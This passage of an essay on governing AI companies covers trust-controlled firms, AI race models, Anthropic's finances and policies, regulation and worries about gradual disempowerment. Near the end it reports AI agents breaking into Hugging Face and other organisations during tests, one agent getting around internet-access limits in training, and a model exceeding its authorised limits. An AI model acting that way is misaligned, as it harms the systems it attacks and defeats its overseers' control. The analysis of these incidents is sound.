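More than half of the trust's money was in Hershey shares, and in July 2002 the trustees put the company up for sale to spread the risk. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) reports that the share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30. The company employed about 6,200 people in the town of Hershey, and residents protested. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked a court to step in.

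On 4 September, 23 days after Fisher's first petition, a judge barred the trustees from committing to a sale until he had ruled on it. *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust* (Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania, 2002) includes his reasoning. He held that an attorney general may ask whether a trustee's decision would harm the public, even if the trust's terms allow it. Fisher did not have to prove that jobs would disappear, because nobody could reverse a completed sale. One appeal judge dissented, warning that the state could now intervene in the decisions of every charity in Pennsylvania.

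The Hershey trustees voted ten to seven on 17 September to abandon the sale, turning down $12.5 billion from the chewing gum maker Wrigley. Their spokesman said the decision was financial, but the Lawrence Journal-World's *Hershey trust decides sale not so sweet* also quotes him saying that they "had to be very mindful" of the injunction.

Klick and Sitkoff estimate that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, including roughly $850 million for the trust. Hansmann and Thomsen reply that Hershey's shares beat the industry average over the four years around the blocked sale. The $850 million might not have helped many children. In 1999 the trust had about $750 million in income that it did not need for the school, and it asked the same court to let it spend some on an institute to study the problems of needy children. The court refused because Milton Hershey had not intended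 one.

The town did not get everything it wanted either. In 2007 Hershey, still under the trust's control, announced plans to cut 1,500 jobs and build a factory in Mexico.

Fisher's success shows that a public official can stop a powerful trust within weeks. But he mostly protected Pennsylvania voters, who had an obvious claim on his attention, unlike children elsewhere who might have benefited from a richer and more flexible charity. Kurie's *From Chocolate to ChatGPT* compares the trust with the OpenAI Foundation, whose local attorney general also has jobs and tax revenue to protect.

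The trust got into trouble despite being supervised. Fortune (2016) reports that in 2016 it dismissed an executive who had pleaded guilty to wire fraud over campaign contributions, and a compliance officer whose letter about the trustees' feuds had leaked. That year the trust agreed with the attorney general to limit trustees to ten years in office.

### Novo Nordisk: a foundation dismisses the board

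The Novo Nordisk Foundation showed in 2025 how quickly a foundation can act when it wants to. It had about 28% of the shares in the drug company Novo Nordisk and 77% of the votes. The company had led the market for weight-loss drugs but lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly, and its share price fell by more than half from its 2024 peak.

The foundation wanted to replace much of the company's board, while the board proposed a gradual renewal. On 21 October the company announced that its chair, Helge Lund, and the six other independent directors would leave. Shareholders elected their replacements on 14 November. The new chair was Lars Rebien Sørensen, who already chaired the foundation and had run the company until 2016.

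A controller with a secure majority can replace a board in less than four weeks if it has candidates ready. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, by comparison, left one board seat empty for more than four months. But the foundation gave up some of its independence by letting its chair run the board he was supposed to supervise.

The foundation also used its strongest power because the company was losing customers and money. It took no comparable public step over an ethical failure in 2023, when the British drug industry's trade association suspended Novo Nordisk for two years. The company had paid for weight-loss training courses that promoted its own drug, without making its role clear enough to the health workers who took them. The foundation may have complained in private.

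### Tata: trustees against trustees

A group of charitable trusts owns about 66% of Tata Sons, the company at the top of India's largest business group. Ratan Tata, who had led the trusts for decades, died in October 2024, and his half-brother Noel Tata took over as chair.

Within a year the trustees had split. In September 2025 four of them refused to renew Vijay Singh, a former senior civil servant, as one of the trusts' representatives on the board of Tata Sons. Indian newspapers reported that the four felt the representatives told them too little about the board's work. Noel Tata and an ally then blocked the four trustees' candidate, Mehli Mistry. In October government ministers met leaders of the group to discuss the dispute. Later that month Noel Tata's side refused to renew Mistry as a trustee, and he left in November.

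The trusts' legal powers had not changed, but the trusts had relied heavily on one respected man to settle disagreements. Anthropic's trustees could face the same problem if they disagreed about a release. The Tata dispute was also partly about information. Trustees who elect directors but then hear little from them have little control over them between elections.

### Two attempts to guard a purpose inside a company

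The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's could defend the ice cream maker's social mission, but Unilever controlled the company and kept responsibility for money and operations. This arrangement worked tolerably until the two sides disagreed about whether a decision concerned the social mission or the business.

In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank. Its owner, Unilever, avoided the ban in 2022 by selling the brand's Israeli business to a local company. Ben & Jerry's independent board sued, arguing that the decision belonged to it, but a judge refused to block the sale, and the two sides settled. The board sued again in 2024, accusing Unilever of silencing its statements about Gaza, and in 2025 it accused Unilever of removing the brand's chief executive without properly consulting the board.

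In December 2025, Unilever separated its ice cream business into the Magnum Ice Cream Company, and Magnum introduced a nine-year limit for the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's. The limit forced out the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. Magnum used it to remove its most persistent critic, though it said it was improving governance, and term limits are a common remedy for boards that choose their own members. A board that can sue the owner but not replace it has to win every dispute, because the owner can keep changing the rules.

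When the news agency Reuters sold shares to the public in 1984, it gave a single special share to a separate company, now the Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company, whose directors must protect the agency's independence and freedom from bias. The share normally has no influence on the business, but if someone tries to take control without the directors' approval, it gives them enough votes to block the takeover.

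The share has a clear trigger, and its holders don't need to understand how a newsroom runs day to day. But in 2007 the Canadian company Thomson offered to buy Reuters, which would put the combined business under the Thomson family's control. One of the agency's founding principles was that it must never pass into the hands of any one interest, group or faction. The guardians approved the deal anyway. Their chair, Pehr Gyllenhammar, argued that the principles would have no meaning if Reuters were too weak to survive.

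He may have been right, and the Thomson family promised to support the principles. The family's holding company now owns about 70% of Thomson Reuters. Guardians who can make an exception may save their company in a financial crisis, but that is also when a buyer is most likely to ask for one.

### How guardians drift

Mission drift can happen even if every trustee is sincere. If each one picks a successor who is 95% as committed to the original purpose (an invented figure), commitment falls to about 60% of its initial level after ten successions, although no single choice looked like a betrayal. In reality some successors will care more than the people who chose them, so accidental differences partly cancel out, but steady pressure in one direction accumulates. Anthropic's trustees consult the company's directors and chief executive about new members. If those executives and directors always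 prefer the more agreeable of two good candidates, the Trust could drift towards their views.

Trustees can also come to see the world as managers do, because most of their information comes from managers. Hansmann and Thomsen found that in 39% of the companies they studied, the foundation's board and the company's board overlapped completely, so the foundation's directors were supervising themselves. Separate boards reduce that problem, but they leave the foundation less well informed unless it has its own staff or a right to see company documents.

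A broadly worded purpose is hard to enforce. Ben & Jerry's board and its owner could argue for years about the limits of a "social mission", and it would be even harder to prove that a decision failed to benefit humanity. A precise rule is easier to enforce but may become outdated. If a charter written in 2020 had banned the release of any model above a certain size, a few years later it would have blocked harmless systems and allowed small, dangerous ones.

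Some founders leave room for changes. In 2007 the Carlsberg Foundation amended its charter so that it had to keep a majority of the brewer's votes but no longer a majority of its shares. This let Carlsberg issue new shares to pay for a large takeover, which helped it grow. The Hershey trust, by contrast, could not get permission to spend its spare income on an institute to study the problems of needy children. These cases suggest that a charter may be easier to change for the company's needs than for anyone else's.

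### Who could correct them

Denmark's public authority for industrial foundations checks their audited reports, which must disclose any deal in which a director has a personal interest. It has occasionally cut directors' fees. Hansmann and Thomsen describe its supervision as light. The authority can enforce the law and a foundation's charter, but it cannot intervene in business decisions, so it would have no reason to act against a foundation whose tobacco company obeyed the law. It can replace directors only for gross violations, which do not include running the company badly.

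A public supervisor for AI companies would need wider powers, including the right to see test results and to ask whether trustees had considered them. But the Hershey case shows the risk of giving that job to a local politician. Klick and Sitkoff point out that elected attorneys general usually gain little politically from supervising charities, so they are likely to neglect most trusts until a dispute attracts public attention. A national body whose members served fixed terms and had their own experts would have less reason to favour one town or state, though the companies it supervised would probably lobby it.

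Courts can act quickly when a decision is both clear and irreversible, as the Hershey sale was. Releasing a model that anyone can download is similar, because the developer cannot recall the copies. Courts are less useful against slow neglect, and they usually need someone with a right to sue. When an association of former Hershey school pupils tried to challenge the trust, a court called its concern "real and commendable" but dismissed the challenge because the association had no such right, Capital Research Center reports. Letting former pupils, employees or affected groups sue would expose more misconduct, but trustees might spend much of their time defending reasonable decisions.

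Publishing a trust's terms takes little effort and would help every other supervisor. Outsiders could argue about the Hershey trust's duties because they could read its deed, but they could not do this for Anthropic's trust, whose agreement was still unpublished in October 2026. Trusts should also publish their trustees' votes and the reasons for them, at least after a delay, so that outsiders can tell whether the trustees ever object.

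The people a company affects could choose some of its trustees. Danish employees have a legal right to elect a third of a foundation's directors, but they had used it in only 21% of the foundations that Hansmann and Thomsen studied. Employees also gain when the company grows, so they are poor representatives of everyone else. An AI company may affect most of the world, which would make an ordinary election impractical.

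Choosing people by lot avoids an election and prevents managers and existing trustees from picking them. In 2024 the Austrian heiress Marlene Engelhorn let 50 randomly chosen residents decide how to give away €25 million of her money. After several weekends of discussion with experts, they divided it among 77 organisations. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) recommends democratic oversight of decisions about AI development, but unless a panel like Engelhorn's makes those decisions, nobody has to act on what the people consulted say.

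A larger panel drawn at random is more likely to reflect the public's majority view. If 30% of the public would side with management in a dispute, management's supporters would be the majority on a five-person panel about 16% of the time. With 25 people, the chance falls below 2%.

Randomly chosen people would know little about AI, and whoever briefed them could sway them. They would probably be better at choosing trustees than at judging a model's test results. A new randomly chosen panel could meet every year, question the trustees in public and decide which should stay. The trustees would keep their longer terms and their own technical staff. Managers would still control much of the information, but they could no longer influence who judged the trustees. No large company appears to have tried this.

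## Competition and the need for capital

Even excellent trustees chosen by a citizens' panel could not solve the problem of competition from inside the company. If they delay a dangerous model and a rival releases a similar one a month later, the company loses sales and the public may be no safer. A controller who sincerely wants to protect the public may decide that the best way is to keep up with competitors.

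### A race that makes every team less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

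A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity", or how much it minds losing. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number μ describes the technology. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race, and when it is small, a team can overtake the others by dropping a few precautions.

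Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own, so they all choose the same safety level s. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s·e more to it than losing, so it gains ε·s·e/μ. But the cut also makes its AI more dangerous in the one race in n that it would have won anyway, so it loses ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = μ/(ne). If this exceeds 1, they take full precautions.

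The table sets μ at 1. The percentages show how the model works and are not forecasts.

| Teams | Enmity | Safety each team chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

The race hurts the teams as well as the public. With five teams and an enmity of 1, each team has a 20% chance of winning and, if it wins, a 20% chance that its AI is safe, so it wins with a safe AI 4% of the time. If all five took full precautions, this would rise to 20%. No team can bring this about alone, because taking more care makes it easier for the others to win.

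*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the model to examine a promise by companies to share extreme profits. A team that will receive part of a rival's winnings is less bothered by losing, so its enmity falls. The pledges by Anthropic's founders don't have this effect on OpenAI or Google, because the money goes to causes the founders choose.

OpenAI and Anthropic together take 86% of what businesses spend on direct access to language models, according to figures from Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, in Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Real competition is less final than the model's single race, because a company that falls behind one month can catch up the next. But some AI leaders expect a decisive moment, when AI systems improve themselves and the first company to get there pulls away. People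 who believe that will care a great deal about losing, however kind they are. On thezvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, such self-improvement is the core of the business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

### One steward among several rivals

Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity and mentioned unequal enmity only as a possible refinement. We can extend their reasoning to a race in which one team is a perfect steward, with an enmity of 0, and every other team has an enmity of 1.

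| Race (μ = 1) | Steward's safety | Rivals' safety | Steward's chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, no steward | | 0.5 | | 50% |
| Two teams, one steward | 1 | 0.82 | 33% | 12% |
| Five teams, no steward | | 0.2 | | 80% |
| Five teams, one steward | 0.40 | 0.23 | 8% | 76% |

When the steward has only one rival, it takes full precautions. The rival then faces a slower opponent and can be more careful too, so the steward makes the race safer even when it loses.

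In this model, a steward that took full precautions against four rivals would win about one race in 5,000. A team that loses protects nobody directly, so the steward has to give up some safety for a better chance of winning. If it is safer than its rivals by a margin d, it wins with probability (1 − d)⁵/5. The good it does is that probability multiplied by d, and this product is largest when d is one sixth. A team that cares only about avoiding disaster therefore chooses a safety level of 0.40, and the chance of disaster barely falls.

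This is the most charitable explanation of why a well-meaning company might cut corners, and it may sometimes be right. But an outsider can't distinguish it from ambition, because a steward that drops precautions to keep up with competitors would make many of the same decisions as a company that simply wants to win, and could give the same reasons.

A clear lead lets a careful team choose more safety without being overtaken. Suppose every team knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to s − Δ. The runner-up's project would then succeed with probability s − Δ, whereas letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to it, where e is its enmity. The runner-up therefore holds back as long as s is no more than Δ/e, a limit that does not depend on the leader's own motives. For example, a leader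 that is 0.3 ahead can choose a safety of up to 0.3 if the runner-up's enmity is 1, or up to 0.6 if it is 0.5.

AI developers don't keep their leads for long. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. It also reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. A developer that released nothing new for six months would depend for revenue on models that customers normally abandon by that age.

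### Can a careful leader raise everyone's standards?

Anthropic's founders have long argued that they can do more for safety from the front of the race than from outside it. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* reported in 2023 that they believed leading on safety requires building advanced models. A company at the front can study the newest dangers, speak to governments with authority and show competitors that a precaution is affordable, none of which the race model includes.

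There is some evidence that AI companies copy each other's precautions. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied its safeguards to its models' abilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar frameworks by May 2024. But rivals find it easiest to copy precautions that cost little, and a leader that later weakens its policy gives them a reason to weaken theirs.

Customers can also reward developers for being careful. Lucas Wyland Walter, a software entrepreneur whom Observer interviewed, argues that responsible development is commercially valuable because businesses need AI they can trust for important decisions. This gives a developer a good reason to prevent mistakes that hurt its customers, but much less reason to prevent a model from helping a paying customer hurt someone else.

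Whether restraint spreads depends partly on how rivals respond to it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the pessimistic case, in which each side expects that if it waits, the other will release its AI anyway and any catastrophe will strike both. Each side therefore expects the same danger whether or not it waits, so the size of the possible catastrophe does not affect its decision, and both sides race.

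*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race and that people overestimate what the winner would gain. If so, a rival's pace depends partly on one's own, and slowing down could slow the rival as well.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in such a contest. Participants took their opponent's previous choices into account when choosing between safe and unsafe development, which gives the optimists some support. But those who had fallen behind chose unsafe development more often. A company's caution may therefore encourage caution in a rival that is level with it, but not in one that is behind. The participants were not running companies, so the experiment is better evidence of how competition influences decisions than of what any particular executive would do.

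### Bills that do not wait for safety tests

AI companies must commit large sums long before any of them wins the competition. Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion in commitments for computing and infrastructure in its filing of 2 November 2026, with about $70 billion due within 12 months, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. Observer reports that the total was $900.9 billion eight days later, with some of it due as late as 2045. The payments due in the first year are slightly more than the $68 billion in revenue the company would take in over a year at its third-quarter rate.

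Anthropic can't easily withdraw from these contracts. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* describes an earlier draft of the prospectus that listed $518 billion of spending. For about 80% of this spending, Anthropic either could not cancel or had to pay whether or not it used the computers.

Even so, Anthropic doesn't have to release any particular model now to pay these bills. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover two years of these payments with no revenue, ignoring its other costs. It has since raised tens of billions more by selling shares.

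A short halt to training may also cost less than it seems. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that less than a third of Anthropic's spending on computing went to serving customers in the first half of the year, and that customers wanted more than the company could supply. If the same machines can both train models and serve customers, a company that stopped training for a month could use them to serve more customers and might earn more that month. It would lose revenue later, when its models were out of date.

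The pressure should grow as more equipment arrives. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest contracts will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything, roughly one and a half times what Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. By signing them, Anthropic has bet that it will sell far more AI in a few years than it does now. A future board that wanted to slow down would have to find the money some other way or persuade the suppliers to renegotiate.

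### Power without votes

Some of the financing penalises slow growth. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* describes an agreement under which Anthropic may pay the chip company Broadcom with up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are loans the lender can exchange for shares. If Anthropic fails to meet certain revenue conditions, the interest rate rises from 9% to 13%, which would add $1.7 billion a year on the full amount. Broadcom could then also exchange the notes for shares at 85% of the market price.

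Under these terms, Broadcom can influence a decision about safety without having a vote. If the trustees wanted to delay a model and the delay would push revenue below the required level, managers could tell them exactly how much it would cost. The penalty under the notes is the same whether revenue is low because the product is poor or because the company is careful.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have a different kind of influence over Anthropic. All three sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it, and Amazon and Google are also large investors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the three companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own, CNA reports. They have already been unwilling to supply all the capacity Anthropic wants because they increasingly regard it as a competitor, according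 to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that Amazon has also offered a credit line that lets Anthropic borrow more, in stages, as Amazon delivers more computing power.

Anthropic relies on Elon Musk, who controls a rival developer, for computing power. It has agreed to pay his company SpaceX up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once everything is running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. CNA reports that the version of the deal in the earlier draft could largely be cancelled with 90 days' notice. If both companies can use that clause, Musk could remove a large part of Anthropic's capacity within three months.

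*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that AI companies have defended themselves against the wrong people. The amoral drift that Hart and Zingales described starts when small shareholders sell to an unscrupulous bidder. OpenAI and Anthropic limited their shareholders' power, but then gave shares to employees and suppliers they could not do without, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders". These groups want profit as much as any investor does, and they can also cripple the company by leaving.

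Employees usually have reason to fear a company that cares only about profit, because it may cut their pay or their jobs. AI researchers have less to fear, since a competitor would hire them at once, and their shares can make them rich. The valuation of OpenAI in its staff share sales rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year. The chapter interprets Sam Altman's return to OpenAI in November 2023 as a victory for superstakeholders, though it admits that this is partly speculation.

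Employees with shares don't always push for profit. When Anthropic quarrelled with the American military in early 2026, hundreds of staff at its competitors Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting the limits it wanted to keep. This suggests that the chapter's account of what employees want is too narrow. But signing required little sacrifice, whereas a long delay to their own company's best product would reduce the value of their shares.

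The chapter considers several remedies. A company could give employees extra shares only if it met safety targets, but whoever measured safety would then decide what everyone earned. The shares would also typically vest after three years, and some dangers may take longer to appear. The company could instead borrow on terms that reward good behaviour, such as bonds it need not repay if it meets its social goals, or cheap debt that converts into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Broadcom's notes work in nearly the opposite way, because their terms get worse when revenue falls short of expectations.

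Few lenders will accept such terms, and no charity could supply sums on the scale of Anthropic's commitments. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, whose paper warns of the "Ben & Jerry's risk", describe the resulting conflict in an abstract on LexBlog: both companies raise money from investors who want profit, then let self-appointed guardians decide how much of it to give up. Investors will tolerate this while growth is fast, but the guardians may not learn how much freedom they have until they need more money.

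### Restraint and retreat in 2026

Since 2023 Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that stopping alone would not help anyone while others continued.

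Kaplan's reasoning fits the race model, in which the leading company can be only as careful as its lead allows. But the old promise would have mattered most in a close race, because that is when a company is most tempted to neglect safety. We know of no pause that Anthropic made under the promise, so dropping it avoided a possible future pause. The policy required the board to approve changes in consultation with the Trust. At that time the Trust had not yet chosen most of the directors, and its advice is not public.

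Three days later, on 27 February, Anthropic lost federal business for keeping a different commitment. The American defence department had wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on the mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a risk to the military's supply chain, a label that threatened its business with other contractors.

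Dario Amodei announced the refusal himself, and we don't know whether the trustees were involved. The refusal put at risk a contract worth up to $200 million, and Anthropic's executives told a court in March that the government's measures could cost the company billions of dollars in revenue that year. A federal judge in San Francisco suspended the measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington left a related designation in force for the time being. Boston 25 News reports that Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year still grew about thirteenfold, to $33.2 billion.

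The dispute is the best evidence that Anthropic's leaders will accept a large loss on principle. It also shows that one company's refusal may achieve little. OpenAI made its own agreement with the department within hours, although it said its contract contained similar limits.

The summer's pauses in AI training followed accidents. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI then halted part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

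Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. It stopped outside evaluations of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI therefore slowed down at about the same time, and neither risked falling far behind the other. OpenAI began releasing its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

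OpenAI's pause later that month was a harder test. On 20 September an agent got around the limits on its internet access during training, and OpenAI said it would halt all other training and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. A week later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

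Anthropic did not wait for OpenAI. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI has not said what its restraint cost, but it still raised $15 billion from investors afterwards, and thezvi was already expecting a 6.2 version of Astra in the autumn. OpenAI may have lost a few months of sales while remaining competitive.

The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee could have ordered the pauses and stopped the release, but we don't know whether it did or whether managers acted first. We also don't know of any action by Anthropic's trustees over the summer. All the summer's pauses came after something had gone wrong, so they show that both companies respond to accidents. They are weaker evidence about whether either would hold back a profitable model because of a danger that had not yet appeared.

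### Amodei's call to slow down together

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators would work inside the companies, the industry would coordinate its pace, and governments would cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first. Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment.

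The prospectus that followed in October is consistent with the essay but much less urgent. In Thezvi's summary, Anthropic will host the evaluators, while the rest "needs to be across the industry or it's no good". According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic warns investors in the prospectus that safety measures may make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also admits there that new models may arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them properly.

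A critic could object that Anthropic gets credit for warning about the race while raising record sums to compete in it. A defender could point to the table above, in which a lone steward with four rivals hardly lowers the danger. Both can be right. The argument for not slowing down alone is respectable, but a company that wanted an excuse would also make it, so a company shows its sincerity mainly by how hard it works for rules that would bind it too.

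### Rules that bind every competitor

In the race model, a rule can lower the risk of disaster and raise every team's chance of success, which no team could do alone. If five teams have an enmity of 1 and the law requires each to choose a safety of at least 0.8, all of them choose exactly 0.8. The chance of disaster falls from 80% to 20%, and each team's chance of succeeding rises from 4% to 16%. Companies may therefore sincerely want a law that requires more safety than they would choose voluntarily.

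*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into impatience, harm that falls on others, and the contest with rivals. A monopoly would remove only the contest. The company could still move too fast, because most of the people it endangered would be outside the company.

The United States has so far relied mostly on promises. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. No court can enforce it. A company that picks and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one, so audits would protect the public better if a public body chose the auditor. They would also protect the public better if the law required them and a bad result stopped the model's release.

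OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September. Anthropic gave $20 million in February to a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was a leading donor to a rival group that opposes state AI laws. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that the industry does not need to slow down together. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) calls the large AI companies' own proposals for regulation "tantamount to self-regulation". The warning is fair, because companies that help write a rule can make it easy for themselves and expensive for small competitors.

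Embedded evaluators could make an agreement to slow down easier to trust. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they know one another's capabilities. With two teams and the model's parameters μ and e both set to 1, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also cites a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two companies to keep to a safe pace. An evaluator might avoid both problems by confirming that each company was keeping to the agreement without revealing its capabilities to rivals.

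Under the present commitments, the companies invite the evaluators and can presumably ask them to leave. Evaluators can warn managers, but they can't stop a release unless a law or contract gives them that power. Competitors who agree among themselves to delay products may violate antitrust law, so a government would have to permit the agreement or, better, impose the delay itself.

The European Union has gone further. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose AI models, evaluate them, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to any company that offers its models in the EU, wherever it is based. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the EU's voluntary code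 of practice for following the rules, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and Meta refused to sign.

A fine alone might not change a decision to release a model. Thezvi puts Anthropic's revenue for the year to September at $35 billion, so the largest fine, 3% of that, would be about $1.05 billion. The company took in that much every six days during the third quarter. An order to withdraw the model would hurt the company much more, but it would protect people only in Europe and would usually come after the release.

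Every such rule is weaker if it leaves someone out. Suppose four of the five teams in the example must set their safety at 0.8 but the fifth can choose its own level. The fifth team would cut its safety to about 0.5 and win half of the races, and the chance of disaster would rise from 20% to 35%. Chinese developers are the obvious candidates for the fifth team. Yeni Şafak reports that the Chinese company Moonshot sells its best model for half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, but this does not limit what their developers may release. If a law held back only the leading American models for six months, downloadable models improving at their present pace would catch up with them after about four months.

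## When the controller no longer needs the public

A law that binds every AI developer needs a government with the power and a reason to enforce it. Governments have usually had reason to look after their citizens because they needed them to work, pay taxes, fight and obey. Companies have needed people as staff and customers. If AI systems did most of the work, governments and companies could manage without much of what people now provide.

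### The argument step by step

A self-interested controller might stop serving the public for the following reasons:

1. Rulers and owners have served people partly because they needed people's work, taxes, purchases and obedience.
2. AI will replace most human labour.
3. Income will then come mainly from owning AI systems and the computers that run them.
4. Spending on people's health, education and freedom will no longer raise that income.
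5. A controller who cares only about income and power will therefore spend less on people.

The first premise has some historical support. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states built schools and extended the vote partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives the more everyday example of Silicon Valley companies, which have offered programmers free meals and laundry because competitors would gladly have hired them. But laws, elections and ordinary decency also protect people, and the argument doesn't show that those would disappear too.

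In McGuire and Olson's model, a self-interested ruler spends on public goods, such as schools and clinics, until the last dollar brings back exactly a dollar in tax. If human skill adds less to output, an extra dollar of schooling raises income and tax revenue by less, so the ruler spends less.

This example assumes that he takes half of all income and that taxes don't discourage anyone. Income is Y = M + 20h√G, where M comes from machines and h measures how much human skill adds to output. His condition then gives G = 25h². The values of h and M in the table are invented.

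| Value of human skill (h) | Machine income (M) | Spending on people (G) | Total income | Ruler's surplus | What workers keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 25 | 100 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 6.25 | 225 | 106.25 | 12.5 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.25 | 1,001 | 500.25 | 0.5 |

The country in the last row is ten times as rich as the one in the first, and its ruler is twenty times as rich. But he spends a hundredth as much on his people, and workers keep a hundredth as much. The fall in h causes this, not the machine income, because G depends only on h. If AI made human skill more valuable, h would rise and the ruler would spend more.

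The best reply to the argument is that even a slightly kind ruler might raise G back to 25, since this would cost the ruler in the last row only about 4% of his surplus. But people would then depend on his kindness, because he would lose almost nothing by withdrawing it.

### Neglect, drift and seizure

Drago and Laine expect the owners of AI to stay in charge and to neglect everyone else. In their account, companies stop hiring junior staff and then replace more senior people. States come to depend on taxes from AI companies, so they have less reason to pay for schools or a welfare state. Drago and Laine call this the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse that economists see in many countries rich in oil or minerals.

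They don't think this outcome is inevitable, because institutions and culture can resist economic incentives for a long time. But they cite historical research suggesting that technology often determines who holds power. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with bronze weapons, and that elite dominated everyone else. Iron later made it possible to arm large numbers of ordinary men, and power spread more widely.

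Kulveit and colleagues describe how even the owners may lose control. They argue that people keep an economy or a state working in their interest explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the system needs people to function and can't neglect them for long without failing. AI would weaken both kinds of influence. A company that insisted on human approval for each decision would lose business to one that let its AI systems decide, so managers would gradually hand over their authority without anybody planning it.

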